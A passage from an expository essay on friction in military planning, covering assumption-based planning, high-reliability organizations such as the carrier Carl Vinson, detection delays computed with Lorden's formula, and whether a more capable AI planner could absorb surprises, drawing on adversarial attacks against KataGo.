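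Planners can only use the method to examine assumptions that somebody has stated. They can find some hidden ones by asking what would have to be true for each action in the plan to make sense, but they may still miss an unexpected obstacle, such as a potato in the tailpipe. The evidence for the method comes mainly from experience in planning exercises rather than controlled comparisons with other methods.

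High-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, run dangerous operations with very few serious accidents. They try to catch failures while they are still small. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Weick and Sutcliffe describe habits these organizations share. Staff treat small errors as warnings, distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to the work as it happens. They also practise recovering from failures and let the person who knows most about a problem decide, regardless of rank.

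On the US carrier *Carl Vinson*, for instance, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers redirected airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, they commended the sailor at a ceremony. In anomaly detection terms, the officers set a very low threshold and accepted the disruption that false alarms cause.

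This evidence is also limited because researchers chose these organizations for their success, so the studies do not show how many others had the same habits and failed. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan documented a series of close calls with US nuclear weapons, which had a good safety record. He found that secrecy and fear of blame had often kept the organizations involved from learning. Carrier crews also repeat similar operations every day, usually without an enemy trying to deceive them, so their record is better evidence about accidents than about surprise attacks.

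### How much a far more capable planner could absorb

Some evidence suggests that a more capable planner would absorb much more friction than today's agents. The data-link exercises show that better information can help pilots a great deal, and GPT-6 Astra's results in unfamiliar games show that broad training can prepare a system for rules it was not given. HYDRA's slow repairs and short list of adjustable quantities look like limits of its design, which a better agent could overcome.

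A more capable planner could also leave more slack. If it could deliver the same supplies with 80 trucks instead of 100, it could hold 20 in reserve. This benefit is hypothetical, and a commander under pressure may instead use the spare trucks to attack sooner.

Even a perfect planner would suffer losses before it detected a change. Suppose the enemy used to shoot down 5 percent of aircraft and now shoots down 50 percent. If the planner sees only whether each aircraft returns and accepts one false alarm per 1,000 sorties, Lorden's formula gives a delay of about eight sorties, during which it would lose about four aircraft. Better reasoning cannot remove this delay, because the planner needs several results to distinguish the change from bad luck. With better sensors, it might learn the missiles' new range from a single shot, but only after the enemy fired it. This conclusion follows mathematically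 from the assumptions about what the planner observes.

Most of the evidence on an opponent's inventions comes from Go. KataGo was far stronger than any human player but still lost to strategies so weak that amateurs could beat them. More skill at the ordinary task may therefore leave large gaps. But people who have learned one version of the ring attack can easily defend against the others, so the failure is avoidable. A planner that generalized as well as people do might close this gap, and it could also search for its own weaknesses before an enemy did. The nine rounds of attack and defence were a search of this kind but did not find every weakness.

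The opponent may have an equally capable planner. Watts argues that in combat the difference in friction between the two sides matters more than the amount on either side. If he is right, an improvement available to both may change neither side's chances. The improvement would still matter for accidents, since hazards such as bad weather do not adapt to a planner that avoids them.

A planner also cannot rehearse an event it has not conceived, but it can rehearse the loss of every road, depot and radio link without imagining a cause. Many inventions would only produce one of those familiar effects. The planner remains exposed to effects its model cannot represent and to choices the enemy has not yet made. None of the experiments in simulated missions or Go measured how often such effects occur in a real conflict, so the size of this remaining friction is a matter of judgement.
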